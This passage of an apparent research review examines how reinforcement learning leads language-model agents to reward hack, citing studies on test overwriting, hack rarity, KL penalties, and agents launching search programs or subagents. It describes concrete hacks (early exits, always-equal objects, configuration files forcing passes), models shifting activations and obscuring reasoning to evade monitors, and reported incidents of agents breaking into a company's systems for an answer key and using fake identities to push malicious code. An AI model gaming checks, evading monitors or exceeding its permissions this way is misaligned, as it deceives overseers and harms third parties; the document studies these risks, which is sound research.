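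The KL penalty was too weak to matter. Wong and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, so hacking nearly every time incurred a penalty of only about 0.007, compared with a reward of 3 for passing.

Training also refined hacks after the model had found them. When Wong and colleagues penalized hacks that another language model detected, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5 to 29 percent, and the share that printed labeled test results from 5 to 21 percent. Both features made the detector slightly less accurate. They already appeared in some hacks in the unmonitored runs, so the policy did not have to invent them. When the detector used the model's internal activations, the model first relied on hacks that the detector already missed. Its activations shifted to evade the detector only after hacking had become the dominant behavior.

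### How rarity affects the speed of learning

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measures how learning speed depends on starting frequency. The company asked a model with 1 billion parameters to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each run had 100 updates of 128 rollouts. The table shows how long the word took to appear in half of the stories and includes the test-overwriting hack for comparison.

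| Rewarded behavior | Frequency before training | Updates until common | Rollouts until common |
|---|---|---|---|
| "forgotten" | 7.81% | 11 | 1,400 |
| "midnight" | 1.56% | 18 | 2,300 |
| "copper" | 0.31% | 45 | 5,800 |
| "Tuesday" | 0.16% | more than 100 | more than 12,800 |
| Overwriting the tests | 0.09% | 80 to 100 | 20,000 to 26,000 |

"Copper" started 25 times rarer than "forgotten" but took only about four times as many updates. In the two-option model, plain policy gradient would need about 25 times as many. GRPO would need about five times as many, close to the observed four, because the number of updates it needs grows roughly as 1/√p0.

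Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rare hacks only take longer to emerge. The data support this only down to about one attempt in 640. All of the starting frequencies are multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday" probably occurred once and "copper" twice when those frequencies were measured. At its starting frequency, "Tuesday" would still appear about 20 times in a run of 12,800 rollouts, while a word with a frequency of one in a million would have only a 1.3 percent chance of appearing at all.

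Developers would like to know before training how rare a given hack is, but measuring this by sampling alone takes an enormous number of attempts. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate the frequency of rare hacks by giving the model reasoning that makes them more likely, then correcting for the effect of that reasoning. Early in training, this method underestimated the rates by orders of magnitude.

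Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the stated task while rewarding the word "silver". The word spread fastest, in 38 updates, when the model had to meet every writing requirement to earn any task reward, which it almost never did. It spread slowest, in 77 updates, when the model could steadily improve at the task. It also spread fairly quickly when the model already had a perfect task score, because only the hidden word then made a difference in reward between rollouts. But an agent that always passes its tests honestly would gain nothing from a hack that only replaces passing them.

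How often a model hacks before training is not enough to predict when hacking will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs with two small Qwen models, mostly in the test-overwriting environment and with a KL coefficient of 0.001. They recorded the first update at which at least half of the rollouts hacked. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point. Models reached it sooner when more rollouts were sampled per problem, as expected if finding the hack is the bottleneck. They also reached it sooner when easy problems came first, perhaps because this grouped the hard problems at the end, where few correct solutions competed with hacks.

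Chance also played a large part in when hacking took over. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a training recipe to predict the median takeover time in five others, the prediction was off by 24 percent on average. For one recipe with a lower learning rate, the error was exactly zero, both for real runs and for their simulator. Deng and colleagues record the last update as the takeover time for any run that doesn't reach the threshold, so the error was probably zero because hacking almost never took over in those runs. If so, roughly halving the learning rate was enough to keep hacking through the same loophole from taking over before the run ended.

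### A set of loopholes that training mostly missed

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a mostly negative result with larger models from the same family. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and the problem descriptions included hints that could in principle let a model work out each one. It trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the algorithm settings, the mixture of exploits, and whether the models had single or repeated attempts. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

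A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to overwrite tests within 100 updates, so model size and family alone can't explain the failure. A more likely explanation is the number of exploits. In the test-overwriting environment, the same exploit works on every problem, so each success makes the model more likely to use it on the others. With 26 exploits spread evenly, each one applies to only about 4 percent of the problems, and learning one may not help with the rest.

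EleutherAI's next experiment supports this explanation. The group fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B found about 25 percent and Qwen3-32B fewer than 5 percent. Qwen3-32B had learned how to hack but had not become much more inclined to do it without being asked.

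Whether training discovers a strategy therefore depends on how general the strategy is, as well as how rare. Training can discover a strategy that starts with a probability of one in 1,000 if it works across most tasks in nearly the same form. If every task needs its own version, a run of the same length may find none of them.

### When the model already knows the hack

In November 2025, Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to reward hack in the company's production coding environments also behaved badly in unrelated tests. They had told the models about particular hacks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents added to earlier training. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward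 Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models worked on competitive programming problems in an environment vulnerable to three hacks: ending the test program early, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a configuration file that turns reported failures into passes.

In one version, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack with most of the KL coefficients tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02). In one run, the model learned to hack and later stopped.

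In another version, the models learned about the hacks only from some 70,000 synthetic documents, and the training had no KL penalty. The two Olmo models reliably learned to hack, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. When the prompt also described the hacks, all four learned to hack. The documents taught the models about the hacks but mostly did not make them more likely to use one before reinforcement learning began. Knowing about a strategy is therefore not enough for a model to learn to use it during training.

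Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration before the models with only documents learned to hack. They sampled more rollouts per problem and raised the clipping limit. Both changes should help if the policy rarely tries the hack.

The KL penalty affected the written reasoning in a way the researchers did not expect. With a coefficient of 0.02, the larger Olmo model still hacked, but its reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This may be because a hack takes only a few tokens, while changing a whole passage of reasoning can add much more divergence. The researchers suggest that the model may have memorized the hack.

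Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used the same three hacks with four other open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on 1,461 hard programming tasks for 500 GRPO updates. The runs whose prompt described the hacks had no KL penalty. The share of solutions that passed the vulnerable tests rose, but the share that passed a stricter check stayed near zero, so almost all the improvement came from hacking. Forbidding the hacks in the prompt delayed them and made them somewhat less common but did not prevent them.

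In the runs that used documents instead, the KL coefficient was 0.01 and the prompt did not mention hacking. All four models learned to hack, but in different ways. Two mostly ended the test program early, one mostly used the configuration file, and the fourth adopted early exits later and less often than the others. The two Qwen models also wrote expected test answers directly into their code, which was not one of the three described hacks.

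These researchers also trained a comparison model without the documents. They did not report how often it hacked, but when they showed its solutions to other agents, those agents almost never produced any of the three hacks. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone seldom found the hacks in 500 updates, although it readily amplified them in models trained on documents describing them. Anthropic's earlier experiment with documents about reward hacking supports the same conclusion.

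Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, provide the clearest measure of how much a prompt can change the starting frequency of shortcuts. They told Qwen3-8B to make the tests pass by any means necessary. One version of the prompt allowed it to edit the tests, and the other allowed it to print the expected outputs directly. About 20 percent of its attempts contained a shortcut. When they removed the permission to print the outputs, the rate fell to about 1 percent.

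Starting from the higher rate, GRPO made cheating common with very little data. In a run of 120 updates and only 960 rollouts, 82 to 91 percent of passing solutions relied on cheating, averaged over checks from update 20 onward. Overwriting tests without such permission took more than 20 times as many rollouts to become common. Cheating also displaced honest solutions. After ordinary training, 5 to 8 percent of attempts passed honestly, compared with 27 to 32 percent when Jiang and colleagues added a strong penalty for cheating.

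The runs set β to either 0.1 or 0.0001. If β is the KL coefficient, as it usually is, making the penalty 1,000 times stronger reduced the share of passing solutions that involved cheating only from 91 to 85 percent. That would be unsurprising, because a behavior can rise from 20 to 100 percent with a KL divergence of 1.6 nats, which is a penalty of only 0.16 when β is 0.1.

A model that learns a hack from a description may also need that description to keep using it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models learned to exploit a loophole nearly 100 percent of the time when the training prompt explained it. After the explanation was removed, they almost entirely stopped. They had learned to use a loophole that the prompt pointed out, but had not learned to look for loopholes in general.

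All of these experiments are good evidence that training reinforces a short, rewarding hack once the policy tries it often enough. They provide little evidence about whether the policy would discover the hack on its own, because a description in the prompt or documents can reveal most of it.

### Shortcuts in training on real software

In environments built from real software projects, agents have found shortcuts that nobody planted. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba trained a model called Qwen-Turbo to fix bugs from GitHub. The team had already removed project history dated after the bug and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. The table shows how often the model took certain shortcuts on its training tasks and how often those attempts passed the tests.

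| Behavior | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the fix to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the test program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up fixes elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
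| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The Qwen Team concludes that its precautions had removed much of the benefit of tampering, because attempts that tampered passed less often than average. That may be right, but the figures mix easy and hard tasks. If the model tampers mainly on tasks where its honest attempts would pass only 10 percent of the time, the 41.5 percent pass rate for attempts that tampered is a large gain. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it could reinforce tampering even though attempts that tampered passed less often overall.

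Without a monitor, the model relied more on hacking as reinforcement learning went on. Its pass rate stayed high late in training, but the share of tasks it solved without a flagged shortcut fell sharply. Averaged across three sets of software problems, the trained model used flagged shortcuts in 37.8 percent of attempts, and 28.6 percent of all attempts both used one and passed. A second model, trained with penalties for flagged behavior, used shortcuts in 1.3 percent of attempts and solved 60.5 percent of the problems without them, compared with 40.2 percent for the unmonitored model.

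This is stronger evidence than the experiments with planted hacks, because the agent found the shortcuts through its own search for information, in environments the developers had already tried to secure. It is weaker than the test-overwriting experiment in one respect, because the Qwen Team does not report how often the model used these shortcuts before reinforcement learning. We therefore can't tell whether training found rare behavior or amplified behavior that was already common.

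*Maco-RL* (2026) describes how a model reused existing code in three software tasks. In one, it displayed the official fix from the project's history, changed the function to match and checked the result. In another, it found a built copy of the missing code and moved it into place. In the third, it recovered the code from a parallel directory and repaired the resulting import errors. These kinds of behavior appeared in both training and evaluations.

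These routes take more steps than overwriting one function, but each step has a visible result. An agent that finds the official fix can recognize that it is useful, and a failed import produces an error message that shows what to repair. Programmers also routinely search a project's history, so the reference policy already assigns the first step a substantial probability.

### What finished models do

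The first systematic reports on finished models came in 2025. In June, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that recent frontier models were overriding or bypassing the code that scored them. OpenAI's o3 cheated in all ten later runs of a METR task that asks for a faster version of a training script. ImpossibleBench, released that October, checks for cheating by giving models tests that conflict with the task description. A model that follows the description should fail, so a pass is a sign that it put the tests ahead of its instructions.

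Newer results show that the rate of hacking depends strongly on what is in the model's context. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues gave finished models ten solutions written by another agent. All ten had passed the vulnerable tests, and many were hacks. They then asked each model to solve a different problem. The table gives the share of these new solutions that were confirmed hacks.

| Model | After examples with a configuration file | After examples with an early exit |
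|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

These rates measure copying, not spontaneous hacking. They show that several strong models can use a hack immediately after seeing it, without further training. Models copied the configuration file more often than the early exit, probably because the file looks like ordinary test setup, while a bare command to stop the program has no obvious place in a solution. Capability alone doesn't determine the rate, since GPT-5.5 is a strong model and almost never copied either hack.

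The same study found that an orchestrator choosing among coding agents could come to favor the ones that hacked, even though the orchestrator itself did not hack. The hacking agents passed more tests, so choosing agents by their results selected for hacking. An agent that delegates this way can end up relying on reward hacks that its own policy would rarely produce.

Fully trained models have also taken much longer sequences of actions to reach a goal. Wong and colleagues cite two incidents from 2026. In one, agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answer key for a cybersecurity benchmark. In the other, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities during a cybersecurity evaluation to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Learned reward hacking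 is one suggested explanation for both incidents.

The incidents show that current agents can carry out long, indirect plans that nobody asked for. They are not evidence that training ever sampled those particular plans, because an agent that has learned to look for answers wherever it can find them could work out the rest of the plan during the task, as in the earlier argument about reasoning.

### Why published rates can be too low or too high

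Developers usually fix a loophole when they find it, which lowers later counts of reward hacking. After *Maco-RL*'s developers saw their models copying solutions, they removed the leaked history, leftover builds and parallel copies, and protected the test files. A model trained in the repaired environment would hack less even if it were just as ready to take a shortcut. But Deng and colleagues note reports from Anthropic in August 2026 that new hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace the company's ability to filter or fix them.

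Counting only successful hacks also understates how often models try to hack. In one of Jiang and colleagues' test sets, where the model could edit the tests, 2,478 attempts contained a shortcut, but only 333 of them passed the visible tests while failing the hidden ones. The failed attempts matter for discovery because the policy is already trying the strategy, and some such attempts could succeed if the task changed or the model became slightly more skilled.

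Training a model against a monitor can reduce hacking, but it can also make hacking harder to detect. OpenAI's Baker and colleagues found in March 2025 that penalizing hacks revealed in a model's written reasoning can fail to stop the hacking and can lead the model to obscure its reasoning. If training penalized the hacks a monitor found, a low count from that same monitor is therefore weak evidence that the model rarely hacks, unless another method confirms it.

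Other choices make hacking look more common than it would be in ordinary training. Researchers who study hacking need it to occur, so they build environments with loopholes and adjust them until it does. Golechha and colleagues switched to harder problems and removed those a much stronger model could solve in one try, which made hacking more consistent. When EleutherAI could not get its Qwen models to hack, it decided to focus on a model family that had hacked more readily. These are sensible ways to obtain a model to study, but the resulting hacking rates don't estimate how often a typical training run would discover a loophole.

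Broad definitions can also raise the count of reward hacks. EleutherAI measured hacking by the difference between results on a weak test and a secure one, but many of the apparent hacks in one run were honest attempts with bugs that the weak test missed. The Qwen Team's categories include searching a project's history, which a programmer might do to understand the code.

The largest gap in the evidence is the number of loopholes that training never found. Developers learn about a loophole mainly when a model exploits it, and they have little reason to search for others or to publish runs without reward hacking. EleutherAI's experiment is unusual because the group knew all 26 exploits in advance and could see that training had mostly missed them.

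## How far editing a test resembles building an optimizer

Reinforcement learning has led coding agents to edit their tests, an indirect route to reward that nobody asked for. One could argue that training should also lead agents to delegate by creating optimizers, since that is another indirect route to reward.

Strong evidence supports the claim about trained agents. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), for example, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than the related model V3 on identical tasks. But this evidence shows only that training finds some indirect routes. EleutherAI's runs missed most of the 26 loopholes planted by the group. The conclusion therefore follows only if creating an optimizer is more like the routes that training found than the ones it missed.

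Reinforcement learning found test editing easily, but not because the strategy was indirect. How easily training finds a strategy depends more on five other features: its probability under the reference policy, the number of steps that must all go right, the delay before the reward, how certain the reward is, and whether partial attempts receive any reward.

### Code that agents learned to run

Running a program to work out an answer falls somewhere between editing a test and training a model, and outcome reward can make it much more common. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5 base models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with an outcome reward, a KL penalty, and no demonstrations of tool use. When a model finished writing a block of Python, the training system ran it and inserted the output into the response.

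Code use dipped early in training and then rose, and one 7-billion-parameter model ended up using code in 89 percent of its responses. Training with the interpreter also made the code more useful. Across seven sets of mathematics problems, a model of that size averaged 31.0 percent when it had trained with the interpreter throughout, compared with 22.7 percent when it could run code only at test time.

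The models learned this behavior in training without being asked to, which is good evidence that outcome reward can spread the use of a helpful tool, but weaker evidence about optimizers. Over 90 percent of the correct responses that used code ran only one program, even when the limit was higher. The researchers suggest that early attempts at several calls earned little reward because the code was poor, and that training then settled on a single effective call. The paper counts a program as one call whether it tries thousands of candidates or just evaluates a formula.

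Later work also found that outcome reward encourages code use only up to a point. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the average number of tool calls from below one to about one per attempt at Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. That model had already learned to use tools from examples. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that still made little use of code. On one hard competition problem, 4 of its 16 attempts ran no code, and the median attempt made two calls. The researchers then deliberately trained for earlier and heavier use. Adding a bonus to the reward made training collapse, so they modified the training method instead. All 16 attempts then ran code, with a median of 13 calls.

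OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports something closer to building an optimizer. For a 2024 programming olympiad, OpenAI had designed a procedure that sampled 10,000 solutions from an earlier model for each part of a problem, grouped them by their outputs on 256 random inputs, and chose up to 50 to submit. OpenAI gave o3 no such procedure and relied on further reinforcement learning. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second, brute-force program and compared its outputs with those of the faster solution on small random cases. o3 scored 395.64 points on the olympiad problems, compared with 213 for the earlier system under the same limit of 50 submissions.

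According to OpenAI, o3's strategy of checking its answers against a brute-force solver emerged during training, without anyone specifying it. The solver is a search program that o3 used in place of the hidden tests, but it only checks the agent's answer rather than choosing it. To make a complete optimizer, the agent would have to add a loop that generates candidate solutions and keeps the ones that agree with the solver, which is a small addition for a model that can already write the other parts.

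OpenAI doesn't report how often o3 checked a fast program against a slow one, or how often the model would have done so before reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already trained o3's predecessor, o1, to write and run code. People in programming contests also routinely use this technique and explain it online. Reinforcement learning therefore probably made a known method more frequent, though it may have taught the model when to use it.

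### When the task is to train a model

The evidence on agents that train other models comes from tasks that tell them to do so, so it shows how hard the strategy is to learn, not how often agents would think of it themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs for data-science competitions. Each rollout was one program that had to load the data, train a predictor and save its predictions. They used 12 competitions for which the untrained model produced a valid solution at least once in 128 attempts, because reinforcement learning could not otherwise make progress.

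Under ordinary training, the agent trained models less and less. On one text-classification task, it settled on a simple logistic regression that ran in under a second, although slower methods scored higher. On another, which asked for the phrase that best conveys a tweet's sentiment, the agent stopped using machine learning. It coded the competition's similarity measure and searched the tweet for the best-scoring phrase.

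This is delegation in the sense used here, because a program chooses among candidates using a proxy for the agent's reward. The agent found this strategy during training, on a task that called for a trained model. One result can't establish a general rule, but it suggests that a search program is much easier to discover than a working training pipeline.

Part of the drift came from a kind of delay that differs from the number of tokens between a launch and its reward. Many training systems run copies of the agent in parallel and update the policy on whichever rollouts finish. In a period of length T, an action a that takes Δt seconds then contributes about

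n(a) = π(a) · T / Δt

samples. A program that runs for 200 seconds therefore gets one hundredth as many updates as an equally probable program that runs for 2 seconds. Yang and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each update by the action's duration. The agent then found slower and better methods, though its running times still tended to fall.

They also gave a small reward for each stage a program completed, such as loading the data or building a model. A separate, frozen copy of the model inserted print statements into each program to record which stages it had completed. Without this partial credit, training runs more often failed to produce any valid solution.

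Other groups have changed the task itself to make such training practical. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that programs for standard competition tasks took an average of 196 seconds to run, whereas unit tests for ordinary software take seconds. They generated new tasks with only 50 to 200 examples each, which cut the average to 14 seconds. They also split the reward into milestones. An agent could earn 0.4 out of 1.0 for correct formatting and a valid output file, and the rest depended on how well its model performed. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way reached medal standard in 27.3 percent of 22 real competitions, up from 13.6 percent.

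In *AceGRPO*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) judged reinforcement learning on whole attempts intractable because a single step can take minutes or hours. Instead, they rewarded each step for its immediate result and saved failed programs as starting points for later practice. This should make an agent better at each stage of training a model. But a step gets no credit for rewards it makes possible later, so the method gives the agent no reason to start a training project whose benefit comes only at the end.

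Designers can also penalize slow work. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) penalizes each action by the reward the agent could expect to earn in the time the action takes. If the agent could expect 0.001 per second, a 200-second training run has to add at least 0.2 to the reward to be worthwhile. Unlike the KL penalty, this penalty grows with the amount of delegated work, at least when the agent has to wait for the result.

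Fully trained agents have become much better at training models during 2026. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) gave agents ten hours and one GPU to improve small language models. The best agent's models averaged 23.2 percent on the target tests, compared with 7.5 percent for the untrained models and 51.1 percent for the developers' own versions. Some agents took a shortcut and downloaded a finished model instead of training one.

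By November, the best agents could match a human expert's recipe on one such task. Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Singularity-Bench*, asked 11 agents to improve a 30-billion-parameter coding model by reinforcement learning within 12 hours. The untrained model solved 38.4 percent of the test tasks, and the expert's recipe raised this to 53.9 percent. Three agents raised it to between 51.7 and 53.3 percent, too close to the expert's result to distinguish from it. Seven of the other eight made gains that could have been noise, and one made the model worse. Some failures came from small technical mistakes, such as rounding that erased the updates or failing to export the trained weights.

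Models can quickly learn to train other models from demonstrations. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, collected recordings of stronger models training other models and kept 324 good sessions. Imitating them raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on PostTrainBench from 13.1 to 30.0. The model learned the skill by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but if developers later use such a model as the reference policy, its attempts to train a model will be more likely to succeed from the start.

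### The four behaviors compared

The table compares the four behaviors, assuming that the agent has access to the necessary files, tools and computing power.

| Feature | Editing a test | Running a search program | Launching a subagent | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference policy | 0.09% in one small model; far higher if the prompt suggests it | Probably substantial on tasks that suit search | High if the prompt recommends it; otherwise sometimes very low | Probably very low unless the task asks for it |
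| Steps that must go right | One short edit | One working script | Instructions, waiting, judging the result | Data, training code, debugging, export, use |
| Delay | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Often minutes | Minutes to hours, or after the rollout |
| Certainty of payoff | High if nothing protects the tests | High if the agent can score candidates | Depends on how the agent divides the work | Low for most agents so far |
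| Do partial attempts pay? | Seldom, but there is little to get half right | Yes, since a weak search can still help | Sometimes | Rarely, unless designers reward milestones |
| Learned or requested? | Learned, sometimes despite instructions | Learned | Learned with encouragement | Requested |

Running a search program resembles editing a test on most of these features, and even a crude search program can be useful. Training a model differs from editing a test on all five. Test editing is therefore fairly strong evidence for "building an optimizer" if the optimizer is a short search script, but very weak evidence if it is a new model.

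The use of subagents is harder to classify because it depends so much on the prompt. Zhou and colleagues also used *Singularity-Bench* to test whether agents would delegate when they could. The task was to build a fast server for a large language model. Two agents, one running GPT-6.1 Sol and the other Opus 5.5, had built-in tools for launching subagents, but neither launched any. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes to itself repeatedly included a reminder not to use subagents unless explicitly asked.

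When the researchers required at least five subagent tasks, the Opus agent's score rose from 7.31 to 10.32, while the GPT agent's fell from 9.70 to 2.09. The Opus agent gave some of its subagents their own GPUs to test their work. The GPT agent kept the GPUs to itself and assigned small patches to its subagents, which tied it to a slower overall design. Each condition had only one run, so chance may explain part of the difference. But the Opus agent passed up a strategy that apparently would have helped it, so even a capable agent with a ready-made tool for launching subagents may have a low probability of delegating.

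### Whether easy exploits lead to harder ones

Training might not have to sample a difficult strategy directly if rewarding easy exploits makes the agent more likely to try harder ones. Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that first rewarded flattery and later rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task it had never practiced, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests to conceal the edit. A model without the earlier training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

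The trained model's rate was about 1 in 730, or 0.14 percent. A result of zero in 100,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100,000, so the curriculum probably made reward editing at least 45 times as common. The small model that learned to overwrite its tests started from a lower rate, 0.09 percent, and ordinary training made that hack dominant. The curriculum could therefore have made reward editing frequent enough for later training to amplify.

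But Denison and colleagues' final exploit still only involved editing files. It was more serious than changing a checklist, but it didn't take many more steps. Their result is good evidence that a willingness to exploit the reward can spread, but weak evidence that an agent will build something that takes many steps.

*Countdown-Code* reports a newer test with openly available models. The researchers presented the number puzzle as two editable files, one containing the problem and the other the code that checked the answer. When they trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then had the other models imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which fewer than 200 (about 1.2 percent) happened to cheat. After this, reinforcement learning drove cheating above 80 percent in two of the models, although Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated.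 When the researchers repeated the process without the cheating examples in one of the models that had passed 80 percent, cheating stayed near zero.

The cheating also spread to other programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, the share of test-passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3 percent to 38 percent in one model and from 4 percent to 41 percent in another. The models had learned to replace the checking code, but on HumanEval they mostly copied expected answers into their solutions, so the tendency to cheat spread further than the technique. Copying an expected answer is no harder than replacing a check, however, so the models had not moved on to a more demanding exploit.

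*Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites a similar 2025 result in which training on low-stakes hacks led models to hack in new ways and sometimes behave harmfully in unrelated settings. EleutherAI's models also found some loopholes outside their training examples, mostly when the prompt asked for hacks. These experiments make it more plausible that an agent rewarded for short exploits would write a search script to game a flawed score. None tested whether such an agent would train a model or carry out a comparably long plan.

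### Short exploits and long tasks

One objection to the analogy is that test editing became common because it takes few steps and earns reward within the same rollout, so an agent can find it by chance and repeat it on the next task. Building an optimizer may have none of these advantages. If so, a high rate of test editing is almost no evidence about whether training would lead an agent to build one.

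The reply is that the objection applies to agents weaker than current ones. Agents now work for many hours on tasks with hundreds of steps. Delegation is also common in the public code that models learn from, and developers now train some models to launch subagents. An agent with this background would not have to discover delegation by chance.

Greater reliability could give reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce, even if the agent is no more inclined to train models. Suppose an agent tries to train a model in 1 of 1,000 rollouts, and success requires 20 steps. A run of 12,800 rollouts contains about 13 attempts. If each step works 80 percent of the time, only about 1 percent of attempts succeed, and the run will probably contain no success. If each step works 98 percent of the time, two thirds of attempts succeed, and the run contains eight or nine successes.

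The reply is less convincing on the other features. A more capable agent doesn't make a training job finish much sooner, and it can't earn reward in the current rollout for a model that only helps in later ones. The two agents that ignored their subagent tools also show that familiarity with delegation doesn't guarantee its use. The overall frequency of delegation in the training data matters less than its frequency in situations like the agent's task. A model's training data may include thousands of training scripts, almost all written by people whose job was to train a model. The model may therefore be good at writing such a script on request but still almost never respond to a failing unit test by training a helper.

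The objection is therefore strong against the prediction that agents will spontaneously train new models, but weak against the prediction that they will write search programs. A search program is short and leads to reward quickly, and these same features made test editing easy to find.

### Serving the task or defeating the penalty

An agent defeats the purpose of a test by editing it, but an agent that tunes a simulation with a search loop may be doing its job well, as long as the score measures what the user wants.

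The same loop can defeat the penalty's purpose when the score is flawed. A search over 10,000 candidates is likely to find any that exploit the flaw, and the highest-scoring one may be something the reference policy would almost never have produced. The agent need not intend this. As before, it may have launched the search because searching usually improves the score.

A third possibility is that training favors delegation because direct work incurs too large a penalty. This would be evasion in the strict sense. An agent that delegates to avoid the penalty should delegate more as β rises, even on tasks where direct work would score just as well, while an agent that delegates because searching works better should still do so when β is zero. The experiments on code use and model training did not vary β to check for this.

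Test editing is a poor guide to how common delegation will become, because developers try to remove test editing but encourage useful delegation. Ordinary delegation could spread much further than test editing has, even if no agent discovers it as a way around a penalty. An agent that has learned to write search loops on tasks that are scored accurately would then probably write them on badly scored tasks too.
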